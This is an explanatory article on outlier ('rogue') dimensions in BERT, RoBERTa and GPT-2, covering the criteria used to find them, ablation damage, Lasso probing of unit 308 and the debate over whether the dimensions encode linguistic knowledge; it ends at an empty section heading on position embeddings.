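# Rogue dimensions in BERT and whether they carry linguistic meaning

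## Hidden vectors in BERT and how outlier dimensions are found

BERT is a transformer, a type of neural network, that Google released in 2018 for processing text. Like all transformers, it represents each piece of a text as a list of numbers. The base model's list has 768 entries, called dimensions. Between 2020 and 2022, several research groups noticed that a few dimensions behave differently from the rest. The same one or two tend to have extreme values whatever the word, in layer after layer. RoBERTa, a model of the same design that Facebook trained for longer and on more text, shows the same pattern, as does OpenAI's GPT-2. Setting the extreme dimensions to zero can severely impair a model. Some researchers thought these dimensions stored linguistic knowledge, while others traced them to word position, word frequency or the mechanics of training.

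A *hidden vector* is the list of numbers that represents one token at one layer. A *dimension* is one position in that list, which researchers name by its index, from 0 to 767. An *outlier dimension* has extreme values or normalization parameters in many layers and for most tokens.

### From a sentence to hidden vectors

BERT works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes an input format that adds two special tokens, [CLS] at the start of every input and [SEP] at the end of each sentence or passage. For each token, the model looks up three learned vectors. The token embedding depends on which token it is, the segment embedding on whether it belongs to the first or second sentence of a pair, and the position embedding on its place in the sequence. BERT adds the three together, so the same word has a different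 input vector in third position than in tenth.

In the base model, the vectors then pass through twelve layers, each with two sublayers. The attention sublayer brings information from other tokens' vectors into each token's vector, using weights that the network computes from the vectors themselves. A token in BERT can draw on tokens on both sides, whereas a token in GPT-2 can draw only on itself and the tokens to its left. The feed-forward sublayer then transforms each token's vector separately. Each sublayer's input is added to its output through a residual connection. This carries the value at position 308 in one layer into position 308 in the next, so it makes sense to speak of "dimension 308" across the whole network.

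Google trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, mainly by having it predict hidden words. The training procedure picks 15 percent of the tokens at random, replaces most of them with a mask token, swaps some for random tokens and leaves the rest unchanged. The model must predict the original tokens from the final hidden vectors. To use BERT for a particular task, researchers add a small output layer and continue training all the parameters on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. A common test task is MNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers can therefore measure damage to a model by its loss on hidden words or by its accuracy on tasks after fine-tuning.

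### LayerNorm

Between the sublayers sits a step called LayerNorm, short for layer normalization, which matters in nearly every account of the outliers. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, set it out as follows, for a vector $x$ with $m$ dimensions:

$$\mu=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}x_j,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(x_j-\mu)^2,\qquad y_j=\gamma_j\,\frac{x_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta_j$$

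The fraction rescales the vector to mean 0 and variance 1 (the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero). Each dimension then gets its own learned scaling factor $\gamma_j$ and bias $\beta_j$, which are the same for every token.

The four-dimensional vector (4, 4, 6, 6) has mean 5 and variance 1, so LayerNorm normalizes it to (−1, −1, 1, 1). If the first three dimensions have scaling factor 1 and bias 0, and the fourth has scaling factor 3 and bias 2, the output is (−1, −1, 1, 5). Setting the fourth scaling factor and bias to zero changes the fourth output to 0 × 1 + 0 = 0, and it would be 0 for any other input too. The other three outputs don't change, because LayerNorm computes the mean and variance before it applies the scaling factors.

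However, the dimension does not stay at zero, because the next attention sublayer can add a new value to it and the LayerNorm that follows has its own bias. To keep the dimension at zero at the end of every layer, Kovaleva and colleagues zero its two parameters in the final LayerNorm of each of the twelve layers. This changes 24 parameters for one dimension and 48 for two, out of BERT-base's 110 million.

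Extreme values can survive LayerNorm because it constrains the vector as a whole, so a single dimension can still be far from zero. In a vector of 768 numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, one number can be as large as √767, or about 27.7, if the others are small and nearly equal. The scaling factor and bias can then move it even further from zero.

BERT and GPT-2 apply LayerNorm at different points. In the notation of *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), with $f$ for a sublayer, BERT computes $\mathsf{LN}(f(x)+x)$ and GPT-2 computes $f(\mathsf{LN}(x))+x$. BERT normalizes after each sublayer, so every hidden vector that leaves a layer is the output of a LayerNorm, whose parameters directly affect the size of each dimension. GPT-2 normalizes only the copy that goes into a sublayer. Its main vector is a running sum that is not rescaled until the end, where *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) notes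 that this arrangement has one additional LayerNorm. Kovaleva and colleagues therefore had to zero weights in the last dense layer of each GPT-2 block instead.

### Cosine similarity, probes and ablation

The usual way to compare two hidden vectors $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity, which measures the angle between them and ignores their length:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

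Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Kawin Ethayarajh's *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) reported that the average between randomly chosen words, which one would expect to be near 0, is well above 0 in almost all layers of BERT and GPT-2 and close to 1 in GPT-2's last layer. This tendency of hidden vectors to point in similar directions is called anisotropy, and it is measured by the average cosine similarity of random token pairs. Trying to explain it led some researchers to the outlier dimensions.

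To find out what a hidden vector contains, researchers often train a simple model, called a probe, to predict some property from it. For example, a linear classifier might predict a word's part of speech from the 768 numbers in its vector. If the probe succeeds, the information can be extracted from the vector, but BERT may not use it.

Ablation tests a dimension by changing its value and measuring the effect on the model's predictions or task scores. Zero ablation sets the dimension to zero. Mean ablation fixes it at its average value, which removes its variation but keeps its usual size. These interventions are very different for a dimension that normally sits far from zero.

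In *Catch the "Tails" of BERT*, Luo (2020) set the extreme entries of BERT's hidden vectors to zero and then compared the vectors with one another. Unlike ablation, this changes the vectors only after the model has finished computing, so it can show how the extreme entries affect measured similarity but not whether the model needs them.

### Rival criteria for an outlier

Kovaleva and colleagues identify outlier dimensions from the model's parameters, without using any text. In each layer's final LayerNorm, they compute the mean and standard deviation of the 768 scaling factors and of the 768 biases. A dimension counts as an outlier if, in at least half of the layers, its scaling factor and bias are both at least three standard deviations from their respective means. According to the per-layer values they publish for BERT-base, dimension 308 meets this threshold in eight of the twelve layers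 and dimension 381 in seven.

Kovaleva and colleagues loosened the rule for some models, lowering the threshold to two standard deviations for RoBERTa and requiring a dimension to be extreme in only a third of the layers for the 24-layer BERT-large. Extreme values can also be small. Kovaleva and colleagues describe the parameters as high-magnitude, but the scaling factor of dimension 381 is among the ten smallest of the 768 in every layer, and that of dimension 308 is unusually small in the early layers and the largest of all in layers 8 to 11.

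Luo examined the hidden vectors directly. He drew 1,000 sentences from a set of film reviews, picked one token from each, and collected its vectors from all twelve layers, for a total of 12,000 per model. He then found which dimension held the smallest value in each vector and which held the largest. In BERT, dimension 557 held the minimum in 96.3 percent of the vectors. In RoBERTa, dimension 588 held the maximum in every vector, and dimension 77 held the minimum in 87.7 percent. The test is simple and hard to dispute, but it identifies only one minimum and one maximum per vector, so it would miss a dimension that always had the second-smallest or second-largest value.

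The criterion of Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, starts from similarity. Because cosine similarity is a sum over dimensions, each dimension has a definite share in it:

$$CC_i(u,v)=\frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

They average this quantity over 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia, then divide by the layer's total anisotropy to get each dimension's share. They call the dimensions with the largest shares, often just one to three, rogue dimensions.

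Later papers changed the definition of an outlier again. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) observed that the parameter test also catches harmless dimensions, so they added the requirement that removing a dimension must hurt accuracy on MNLI at least five times as much. This gives a cleaner list, but it also makes outliers damaging by definition, so their damage no longer counts as a finding. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) uses only variance and counts dimensions whose variance across sentences is five times the average.

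Still, the criteria often agree. Luo and Kovaleva's group worked independently and used quite different tests, but both identified dimensions 77 and 588 in RoBERTa-base. When the minimum for RoBERTa's opening token was not at dimension 77, Luo found it at 453 or 551, which are both among the candidates that Kovaleva's group lists for that model.

### A large mean is not a large variance

A dimension can have an extreme mean or an extreme variance, and papers differ in how they describe the outliers. For example, if dimension A takes the values 10, 10, 10 and 10 for four tokens, it has mean 10 and variance 0. If dimension B takes the values 10, −10, 10 and −10, it has mean 0 and variance 100.

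The difference affects cosine similarity. Suppose two tokens have the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), where the first entry is dimension A. Their cosine similarity is 100/101, or 0.99, although they have nothing in common in the other two dimensions. Every pair of tokens will look nearly identical, and the small differences between pairs come from the ordinary dimensions. If the first entry is dimension B instead, some pairs score 0.99 and others, such as (10, 1, 0) and (−10, 0, 1), score −0.99. These scores average to about 0 over many random pairs. The measure of anisotropy is then low, even though a single dimension determines which tokens count as similar. Timkey and van Schijndel point out this possibility themselves, and ranking dimensions by their average share of cosine similarity would miss such a dimension.

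The outliers in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (Luo, Kulmizev and Mao, 2021) resemble dimension A, with large values that vary little from vector to vector. Timkey and van Schijndel report that their rogue dimensions have both a mean far from zero and a disproportionately high variance. Their most striking example comes from XLNet, another transformer of the same period, where dimension 667 averages 180 in the last layer while the other dimensions average about −0.08.

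Part of this disagreement may arise from what a dimension's variation is compared with. For example, a dimension with mean 180 and standard deviation 8 would vary little relative to its mean, but it would have a hundred times the variance of ordinary dimensions with standard deviation 0.8.

The LayerNorm parameters suggest that individual outliers differ too. The bias moves all tokens by the same amount and so shifts the mean, while the scaling factor stretches or shrinks the differences between tokens. In layer 11 of BERT-base, where the average scaling factor is 0.82, dimension 381 looks shifted, with a scaling factor of 0.19 and a bias of 1.23. Dimension 308 looks more stretched, with a scaling factor of 1.67 and a bias of −0.67. This is only a hint, because the normalized values can be far from zero even before they are scaled and shifted.

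### Which dimensions, in which model

Luo reports one outlier dimension in BERT, 557, while Kovaleva and colleagues report two, 308 and 381. They studied different models, which Google trained separately. Luo's first version specifies the "base sized and cased" BERT from the Hugging Face library, which keeps capital letters. Kovaleva and colleagues used BERT-base-uncased, which converts all text to lower case. Different numbering does not explain the discrepancy, because Kovaleva and colleagues count from zero and their indices for RoBERTa match Luo's.

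| Model | Outlier dimensions | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base-uncased | 308, 381 | Kovaleva and colleagues; Puccetti and colleagues |
| BERT-base-cased | 557 | Luo |
| RoBERTa-base | 77, 588 | Luo; Kovaleva and colleagues; Puccetti and colleagues |
| Multilingual BERT | 159, 327, 757 | Kovaleva and colleagues |
| MultiBERT, seed 1 (a retrained BERT-base) | 218, 674 | Puccetti and colleagues |
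| BERT-medium, Google's release | 400, 427 | Kovaleva and colleagues |
| BERT-medium, retrained | 417 | Kovaleva and colleagues |
| BERT-medium, retrained | 281, 378 | Puccetti and colleagues |
| XLNet-base, last layer | 667 | Timkey and van Schijndel |

A dimension's index is arbitrary. The architecture treats dimension 308 the same as dimension 12, and renumbering all 768 dimensions and rearranging the weights to match would not change what the network computes. Which dimensions become outliers depends on the random starting weights and how training proceeds. The three BERT-medium models in the table have the same architecture but no outlier index in common.

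Distilled models, smaller networks whose training begins with weights copied from a larger one, also suggest that starting weights influence where outliers appear. Luo and colleagues found the outlier of distilled BERT at dimension 557 again, and those of distilled RoBERTa at 77 and 588. But starting weights do not fully determine the positions. Puccetti and colleagues trained three BERT-medium models from identical starting weights on differently prepared text. Two developed a damaging outlier at 378, and the third had outliers at 353 and 362.

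So a claim about "dimension 308" applies to one set of trained weights. The general pattern, a few fixed dimensions with extreme values, can carry over from model to model, and the rival explanations have to account for that pattern.

### The main papers by date

- **November 2020:** Luo posts *Catch the "Tails" of BERT*, which links the extreme dimensions to anisotropy.
- **June 2021:** Puccetti, Miaschi and Dell'Orletta publish *How Do BERT Embeddings Organize Linguistic Knowledge?*, a study with probes.
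- **August 2021:** Kovaleva and colleagues publish *BERT Busters*, on LayerNorm parameters and the damage from zeroing them.
- **August 2021:** Luo and colleagues publish the expanded version of Luo's paper, which traces the outliers to position embeddings.
- **September 2021:** Timkey and van Schijndel post *All Bark and No Bite*, on rogue dimensions and similarity measures.
- **May 2022:** Puccetti and colleagues post their paper on token frequency.

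## The view that outlier dimensions hold knowledge the model needs

Experiments show that removing two of BERT's 768 dimensions can take away much of its ability, which is good evidence that the model relies on these outlier dimensions. A separate claim is that they store linguistic knowledge, such as the grammatical structure of a sentence. That claim goes back mainly to one cautious sentence in a 2021 paper.

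### Removing outliers from pre-trained models

Kovaleva and colleagues hid tokens in held-out Wikipedia text and measured each model's cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token. When they zeroed dimensions 308 and 381 in every layer of BERT-base, its loss rose from 2.30 to 4.53. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 10 percent to about 1 percent. Zeroing RoBERTa's outlier dimensions raised its loss from 1.99 to 7.85, which corresponds to a fall from 14 percent to 0.04 percent. When they instead zeroed two ordinary dimensions chosen at random, the loss over 1,000 draws averaged 2.31 for BERT-base and 2.00 for RoBERTa.

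The damage varied a good deal between models. Multilingual BERT went from 1.93 to 6.92 without its three outliers, while the much smaller BERT-small went only from 2.26 to 2.93. A single dimension could do a lot of harm too, and RoBERTa's worst one raised its loss to 5.23. (In their text, Kovaleva and colleagues put the rise from one dimension at almost fourfold, but in their table it takes both dimensions to reach that.)

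One of their examples uses a passage about the film *Ghostbusters* with six hidden words. The intact RoBERTa restored four of them and made plausible guesses for the other two. It did about as well with two random dimensions removed. With the two outlier dimensions removed instead, it guessed "dinner" where the text had "action", and it also replaced words that weren't hidden. So removing the outliers does more than make the model less precise on difficult words.

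In BERT-base, zeroing dimension 308 alone added 1.03 to the loss, and zeroing dimension 381 alone added 0.14. Zeroing both added 2.23, nearly twice the sum. If each dimension held separate knowledge, one might expect the increases to roughly add up. The excess could mean that the two dimensions overlap, so that one partly compensates for the loss of the other. It could equally mean that the network tolerates one large disturbance better than two, and the loss figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

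### Damage on language tasks

Kovaleva and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT-base on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English language tests, and then zeroed the outliers. The largest drop came on STS-B, where the model rates how similar two sentences are in meaning. Its score, a correlation with human ratings, fell from 88.8 to 44.7. On MNLI, accuracy fell from 84.1 to 56.2 percent, where guessing among the three answers gives about 33. Zeroing random pairs of ordinary dimensions changed no score by more than 1.1 points on average.

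These results came from one fine-tuning run per task. Puccetti and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 with five runs per task. Each cell below gives the points lost in the original run, then the average loss over the five runs.

| Task | What the model judges | Without 308 | Without 381 | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are | 23.4 / 32.1 | 4.4 / 10.9 | 44.1 / 53.3 |
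| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.2 / 9.6 | 22.2 / 23.1 | 32.3 / 41.0 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 2.2 / 3.1 | 13.7 / 11.3 | 27.9 / 26.1 |
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | 0.6 / 2.0 | 3.4 / 4.9 | 20.8 / 16.8 |
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | 1.0 / 2.0 | 10.8 / 11.3 | 13.0 / 16.5 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 1.9 / 2.5 | 7.3 / 11.1 | 12.2 / 16.9 |
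| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 7.2 / 4.2 | 5.0 / 10.5 | 10.0 / 11.0 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 10.5 / 30.3 | 4.6 / 19.7 | 8.6 / 29.2 |

The replication confirms the main effect, and removing one or two random dimensions again did almost nothing. It also shows that some of the original figures are very imprecise. Without dimension 308, the STS-B score had a standard deviation of 17.4 points across the five runs. On MRPC the standard deviations ranged from 12 to 16 points, so the order of the three conditions on that task is unreliable.

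Which of the two dimensions matters more varies by task, but the split doesn't follow the difference between meaning and grammar. Dimension 308 matters most for STS-B, a test of meaning, and dimension 381 for CoLA, a test of grammar. But removing 381 also causes nearly all the damage on QQP, which, like STS-B, tests whether two texts mean the same. The more important dimension also depends on fine-tuning, since removing 308 does more harm when BERT predicts hidden words without fine-tuning. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mainly changes the later layers, where 308 has most of its effect, and so partly makes up for the loss of 308.

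In RoBERTa, the damage depends even more on which dimension is removed. Puccetti and colleagues report that MNLI accuracy fell from 87.6 to 85.5 percent without dimension 77, to 59.4 percent without dimension 588, and to 44.9 percent without both. On QNLI, which has two possible answers, accuracy fell from 92.7 to 50.6 percent, no better than guessing.

### Size alone, and other models

Kovaleva and colleagues tested whether removing any large parameters from BERT-base would do as much harm as removing the outliers. They selected the largest LayerNorm scaling factors, or the largest biases, from any layer and dimension, and zeroed each one along with the bias or scaling factor at the same position. They changed the same total number of parameters as when they removed the outliers.

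| What they zeroed in BERT-base | Loss with 24 parameters zeroed | Loss with 48 parameters zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 2.31 | 2.32 |
| Largest scaling factors | 2.72 | 2.74 |
| Largest biases | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Dimension 381 | 2.44 | |
| Dimension 308 | 3.32 | |
| Dimensions 308 and 381 | | 4.53 |

Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that size matters, but so does having extreme parameters at the same position across layers. The comparison of 48 parameters supports this conclusion. The comparison of 24 is closer, since removing the largest biases does almost as much harm as removing dimension 308 and far more than removing 381. The two methods also probably remove many of the same parameters, which makes their effects hard to separate. In the per-layer values the researchers published, the largest of the 768 biases belongs to 308 or 381 in eight of the twelve layers.

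They found similar sensitivity in other transformers. Disabling two dimensions raised the loss of ELECTRA's generator from 4.8 to 8.1 and that of XLNet from 5.2 to 8.4, each on the model's own training task. BART's loss on summarizing news articles rose from 3.1 to 4.4. For these models they disabled each dimension in turn and picked the most damaging ones, which partly explains why the effects were so large. But only a few dimensions in each model stood out.

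GPT-2 looked much more robust at first. In its large version, disabling the most damaging dimension raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, and Kovaleva and colleagues thought the model's size might protect it. However, disabling six dimensions at once multiplied its perplexity by more than 300. These results are compatible but easy to misread, because one is given as loss and the other as perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. Disabling the single dimension multiplied perplexity by only about 1.2, while disabling six added about 5.7 to the loss.

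Removing outlier dimensions can also harm models that don't process language. Puccetti and colleagues applied the size criteria to Vision Transformer, a model for classifying images, and found two candidate outliers, dimensions 187 and 759. Removing both lowered accuracy from 92.5 to 84.9 percent on a test with 100 kinds of image, but barely changed it on a test with ten. An image classifier has no grammar to store, so its outliers must matter for some other reason. Damage after removal therefore doesn't by itself show that BERT's outliers hold linguistic knowledge, though they could still have a different role from those in Vision Transformer.

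Kovaleva and colleagues wrote that BERT "heavily relies on" the outlier dimensions and that it was "not clear why these features emerge", but they did not claim that the dimensions store linguistic knowledge. They also found that a model largely recovers if the dimensions are removed before fine-tuning, which makes it harder to argue that the information in them is irreplaceable.

### Unit 308 in the Lasso study

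The linguistic reading comes from probing the model rather than removing parts of it. In *How Do BERT Embeddings Organize Linguistic Knowledge?*, Puccetti, Miaschi and Dell'Orletta (2021) investigated whether BERT keeps information about a sentence in a few dimensions, which they call units, or spreads it over many. They trained probes on BERT's hidden vectors and looked at which units the probes used.

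They used 23,943 English sentences that linguists had annotated with parts of speech and grammatical relations. From the annotations they computed 68 properties of each sentence. Some were simple, such as the number of words or the average word length. Others described the grammar, such as the depth of the syntactic tree, the share of verbs in a particular tense, or how often the subject comes before the verb.

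They represented each sentence by one vector, either the hidden vector of the opening [CLS] token or the average of the vectors of all the words. For each of the 68 properties and each of BERT-base-uncased's twelve layers, they fitted a regression that predicts the property from the vector, for a total of 816 regressions per way of representing a sentence.

The regressions were of a type called Lasso. Ordinary regression minimizes the prediction error and normally gives all 768 inputs some weight. Lasso adds a penalty equal to the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. The penalty pushes many coefficients to exactly zero, leaving only inputs that reduce the prediction error by more than they add to the penalty. Puccetti, Miaschi and Dell'Orletta chose $\lambda$ separately for each property and layer by testing a range of values on held-out sentences,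 aiming for the best predictions with as few non-zero coefficients as possible.

They then counted how often each unit had a non-zero coefficient in the regressions. Unit 308 had one far more often than the average unit, which they wrote "could suggest" that it is particularly relevant for encoding almost all of the properties they had tested.

This remark is tentative, and the rest of the paper does not depend on it. Neither the abstract nor the conclusion mentions unit 308. The main findings are that predictions tended to improve as the regressions kept more units, and that regressions for related properties used similar units. Puccetti, Miaschi and Dell'Orletta concluded from how the selected units changed between neighbouring layers that the information is not localized in BERT's vectors. They didn't refit the regressions without unit 308 to see how much worse the predictions became.

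Later papers stated the claim more firmly, including one by its own first author. In their 2022 paper, Puccetti and colleagues cite the earlier study as having found that the outlier parameters are "particularly relevant in several linguistic probing tasks". The earlier study had written only "could suggest", and about a single unit. The 2022 paper nevertheless argues for a different account, in which the outliers arise from the very uneven frequency of words in the training text.

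### Lasso may simply prefer a wide dimension

A unit can keep a nonzero coefficient in many Lasso regressions either because it is informative or because its values are spread widely. Lasso penalizes the size of a coefficient, and a widely spread input needs only a small one. Neither the 2021 paper nor the 2022 paper considers this second explanation for unit 308. It is an inference from how Lasso works, and no published experiment has tested it on these regressions.

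The effect is easiest to see with a single input $x$. Suppose $x$ has mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, the target $y$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is $r$. The average of $xy$ is then $sr$, and the average of $x^2$ is $s^2$. Lasso chooses the coefficient $\beta$ that minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{E}\big[(y-\beta x)^2\big]+\lambda|\beta| \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}-\beta s r+\tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2 s^2+\lambda|\beta|$$

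Take $r$ to be positive. A negative $\beta$ would only make things worse, so the minimum lies at zero or above. For positive $\beta$, the slope of the expression is $-sr+s^2\beta+\lambda$. If $sr$ is no larger than $\lambda$, this slope is positive for every positive $\beta$. Any weight on the input then costs more than it gains, and the best coefficient is zero. If $sr$ is larger than $\lambda$, the slope reaches zero at $\beta=(sr-\lambda)/s^2$. The case of negative $r$ is the mirror image, so in general

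$$\hat{\beta}=\operatorname{sign}(r)\,\frac{\max(s|r|-\lambda,\;0)}{s^2}$$

Lasso therefore keeps the input only if $s|r|>\lambda$. *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (Larsson and Wallin, 2025) gives the corresponding formula for several inputs that do not overlap.

Suppose the penalty $\lambda$ is 0.4. A narrow dimension with $s=0.5$ has a correlation of 0.6 with the target, so it could explain 36 percent of the target's variance by itself. Its product $s|r|$ is 0.3, which is below the penalty, so Lasso drops it. A wide dimension with $s=5$ has a correlation of only 0.1, so it could explain 1 percent of the variance by itself. Its product is 0.5, which is above the penalty, so Lasso keeps it with a coefficient of (0.5 − 0.4)/25 = 0.004.

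The usual remedy is to standardize the inputs first by dividing each one by its standard deviation, so that both dimensions have $s=1$. Lasso then keeps the informative dimension, whose product becomes 0.6, and drops the weak one, whose product becomes 0.1. This reverses the earlier choice, although the information in the two dimensions hasn't changed.

With 768 overlapping inputs the algebra is more complicated, but the preference for units with larger spread remains. A unit is excluded only if its covariance with what the other units leave unexplained is no larger than $\lambda$, and that covariance grows in proportion to the unit's spread. Choosing $\lambda$ on held-out data does not remove the preference. With one input, the correlation must exceed $\lambda/s$ for the input to be included, so for any $\lambda$, a dimension with ten times the spread needs only a tenth of the correlation.

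So it matters whether the BERT vectors were standardized. Puccetti, Miaschi and Dell'Orletta explain how they chose $\lambda$ but do not mention rescaling the vectors. Statisticians normally standardize before using Lasso. In the blog post *Standardization in sparse penalized regressions (1)* (2022), the statistician xiangli2pro quotes a warning that Lasso otherwise tends to select high-variance variables even if they are irrelevant, and notes that glmnet, a popular package, standardizes by default. Researchers who probe neural networks often don't standardize. According to *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), most earlier work trained linear probes on raw values. If the 2021 regressions used standardized vectors, the prominence of unit 308 needs an explanation other than scale.

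BERT's LayerNorm parameters give the scale explanation some support, but only in layers 8 to 11, where dimension 308 has the largest scaling factor. In the other eight layers its factor is below average, so its values could have a wide spread there only if they already vary unusually much before LayerNorm scales them. The 2021 paper reports only the total count for each unit across layers, so readers cannot check whether 308's count in the regressions comes mainly from layers 8 to 11.

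Dimension 381 is another hint that the Lasso count does not reflect how much the model needs a dimension. Removing 381 does more damage than removing 308 on most GLUE tasks, so if the count reflected need, 381 should have stood out too. But its small scaling factors would tend to keep its spread narrow, and Puccetti, Miaschi and Dell'Orletta do not single it out.

Sentence length, like scale, could explain why unit 308 stands out. Many of the 68 properties depend on length, since longer sentences tend to have deeper trees, longer grammatical links and more repeated words. A unit that tracked only length could therefore help with a large share of the regressions. An easy test of both explanations would be to standardize the vectors, remove the part of each property that length explains, and check whether unit 308 still stands out.

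Even when a method selects dimensions fairly, the ones it leaves out may contain the same information. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, trained classifiers to recognize parts of speech from small sets of BERT's dimensions. Accuracy averaged 93 percent with the 30 dimensions that Lasso ranked highest, 81 percent with 30 random ones, and 92 percent with 100 random ones. Information about parts of speech is available almost everywhere in the vector, although the classifier can also learn some of the task by itself.

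### One dimension that nearly solves a task

The strongest later support for the idea that outliers carry useful information comes from William Rudman, Catherine Chen and Carsten Eickhoff, in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*. They asked how well a fine-tuned model's answers can be read from a single dimension. They fine-tuned eight models on five GLUE tasks with two possible answers, using four random seeds, and found the dimension with the highest variance in each model's final sentence vectors. They then classified every sentence by whether its value in that dimension, $x_\rho$, was above or below a threshold:

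$$\text{answer}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x_\rho\le \mu_\rho+\epsilon\\[2pt] 1 & \text{if } x_\rho>\mu_\rho+\epsilon\end{cases}$$

Here $\mu_\rho$ is the dimension's mean over 500 training sentences. They tried values of $\epsilon$ from −50 to 50 in steps of 0.5, reversed the two answers where that worked better, and tested the best rule on held-out sentences.

For GPT-2, this crude rule did nearly as well as the whole model, averaging 79.7 percent accuracy over the five tasks, against 81.9 percent with all 768 dimensions. On film reviews it reached 91.7 percent, against 91.8. The rule did worse for BERT, where average accuracy fell from 83.6 to 69.4 percent, and for RoBERTa, where it fell from 88.2 to 71.2 percent. In BERT, the information was usually in a different dimension. On QNLI, the highest-variance dimension gave 69.7 percent, while the best single dimension gave 89.7 percent,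 against 90.1 for the full model.

The averages make the single-dimension rule look somewhat better than it is, because guessing can already score well. On MRPC, always giving the more common answer is right 68.4 percent of the time. BERT's full vector reached 84.8 percent and its highest-variance dimension reached 76.0 percent, so the single dimension lost more than half of the improvement over guessing. The scores for the best single dimension also involve some luck, since Rudman and colleagues report the highest score among all of a model's dimensions. In seven cases that score was higher than the full model's.

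Rudman and colleagues found that high-variance dimensions generally classify better, with RTE and MRPC as partial exceptions. This may seem to show that outliers are where a model keeps its knowledge, but fine-tuning could produce the same pattern by itself. Suppose that it moves the sentence vectors for the two answers apart, so that dimension $i$ has the value

$$h_i=a_i+c\,u_i+\text{noise}$$

where $c$ is +1 for one answer and −1 for the other, and $u_i$ is how far fine-tuning has moved this dimension. Let the noise be normally distributed with variance 1, and let the answers be equally common. A dimension with $u_i=0.5$ then has variance 1.25 and classifies 69 percent of sentences correctly. One with $u_i=2$ has variance 5 and gets 98 percent right. The second dimension has a high variance because it separates the answers, whatever it was like before fine-tuning.

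Rudman and colleagues counted two outlier dimensions in BERT before fine-tuning and 62 afterwards across all tasks and seeds. The average variance of the most extreme one grew from 0.10 to 4.87. Most of the outliers in the fine-tuned BERT were therefore new. GPT-2 better supports the view that existing outliers hold information the model needs. Its count rose only from six to eight and its top three stayed the same, so fine-tuning seems to have encoded the answer in dimensions that were already extreme.

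A dimension can store the answer to a task without storing knowledge of the language. When the value of one dimension indicates whether a film review is positive, the earlier layers have already computed that result from the review, using hundreds of other dimensions. The dimension that holds the result need not contain anything about syntax or word meaning that the model could use on another sentence or for another purpose. Storing task answers also cannot explain the damage to hidden-word prediction that Kovaleva and colleagues measured, because those models had not been fine-tuned and had no task answers to store.

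A dimension may also help with language modelling without representing any property of the sentence. For example, *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) traces the last-layer outliers of newer models to a heuristic of predicting common words. Rudman and colleagues tested only two-way classification in fairly small models. They could not explain why the highest-variance dimension works in some models but not others, and they advised against generalizing from one model to the rest.

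### What a model encodes and what it uses

Even if a probe can predict sentence length and tree depth from unit 308, BERT may not use that information. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) give this warning about research that ranks single dimensions. They also warn that researchers tend to judge a ranking by a probe's accuracy, although a good probe can do well with a poor ranking. In some of their tests, one type of probe was more accurate with randomly chosen dimensions than another was with the dimensions it had ranked highest.

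They worked mainly with multilingual BERT and grammatical attributes such as gender, number and tense. After ranking the dimensions for an attribute, they changed the top ones in a single layer and looked at which word the model produced. The result would be convincing if only that attribute changed. For example, altering the dimensions that hold tense should turn "makes" into "made", not "prepared".

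Zeroing dimensions almost never had such an effect. In most of their tests, Antverg and Belinkov could zero 200 to 400 of the 768 dimensions without changing the model's error rate. This is compatible with the fragility that Kovaleva's group found, because the model could see the words it had to produce and the changes affected only one layer. When errors did appear, the model mostly produced common words such as "and" or "if", and once 600 or more dimensions were zeroed, it produced meaningless punctuation. These errors gave little information about the attribute used to rank the dimensions.

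Shifting the values worked much better than zeroing them. For Spanish gender, the researchers took 50 dimensions in layer 2 and moved each one from its average for one gender towards its average for the other. The model then made errors in 49 percent of cases, including 37 percent in which it produced the same dictionary word in the wrong gender. When they zeroed the same 50 dimensions, the error rate was 1 percent and none of the errors was a change of gender. So the model used gender information in those dimensions, which zeroing them had failed to reveal.

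By this standard, the evidence that 308 and 381 hold linguistic knowledge is weak. Puccetti and colleagues came closest to a specific test when they checked which parts of speech BERT predicts without its outliers. With both dimensions removed, the model replaced a hidden adjective with another adjective only 35 percent of the time, with a noun 16 percent and with punctuation 10 percent. Overall, its predictions shifted towards nouns, punctuation, symbols and prepositions. That looks more like the general breakdown that Antverg and Belinkov saw after zeroing many dimensions than like the loss of one grammatical distinction.

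## The view that they come from position embeddings

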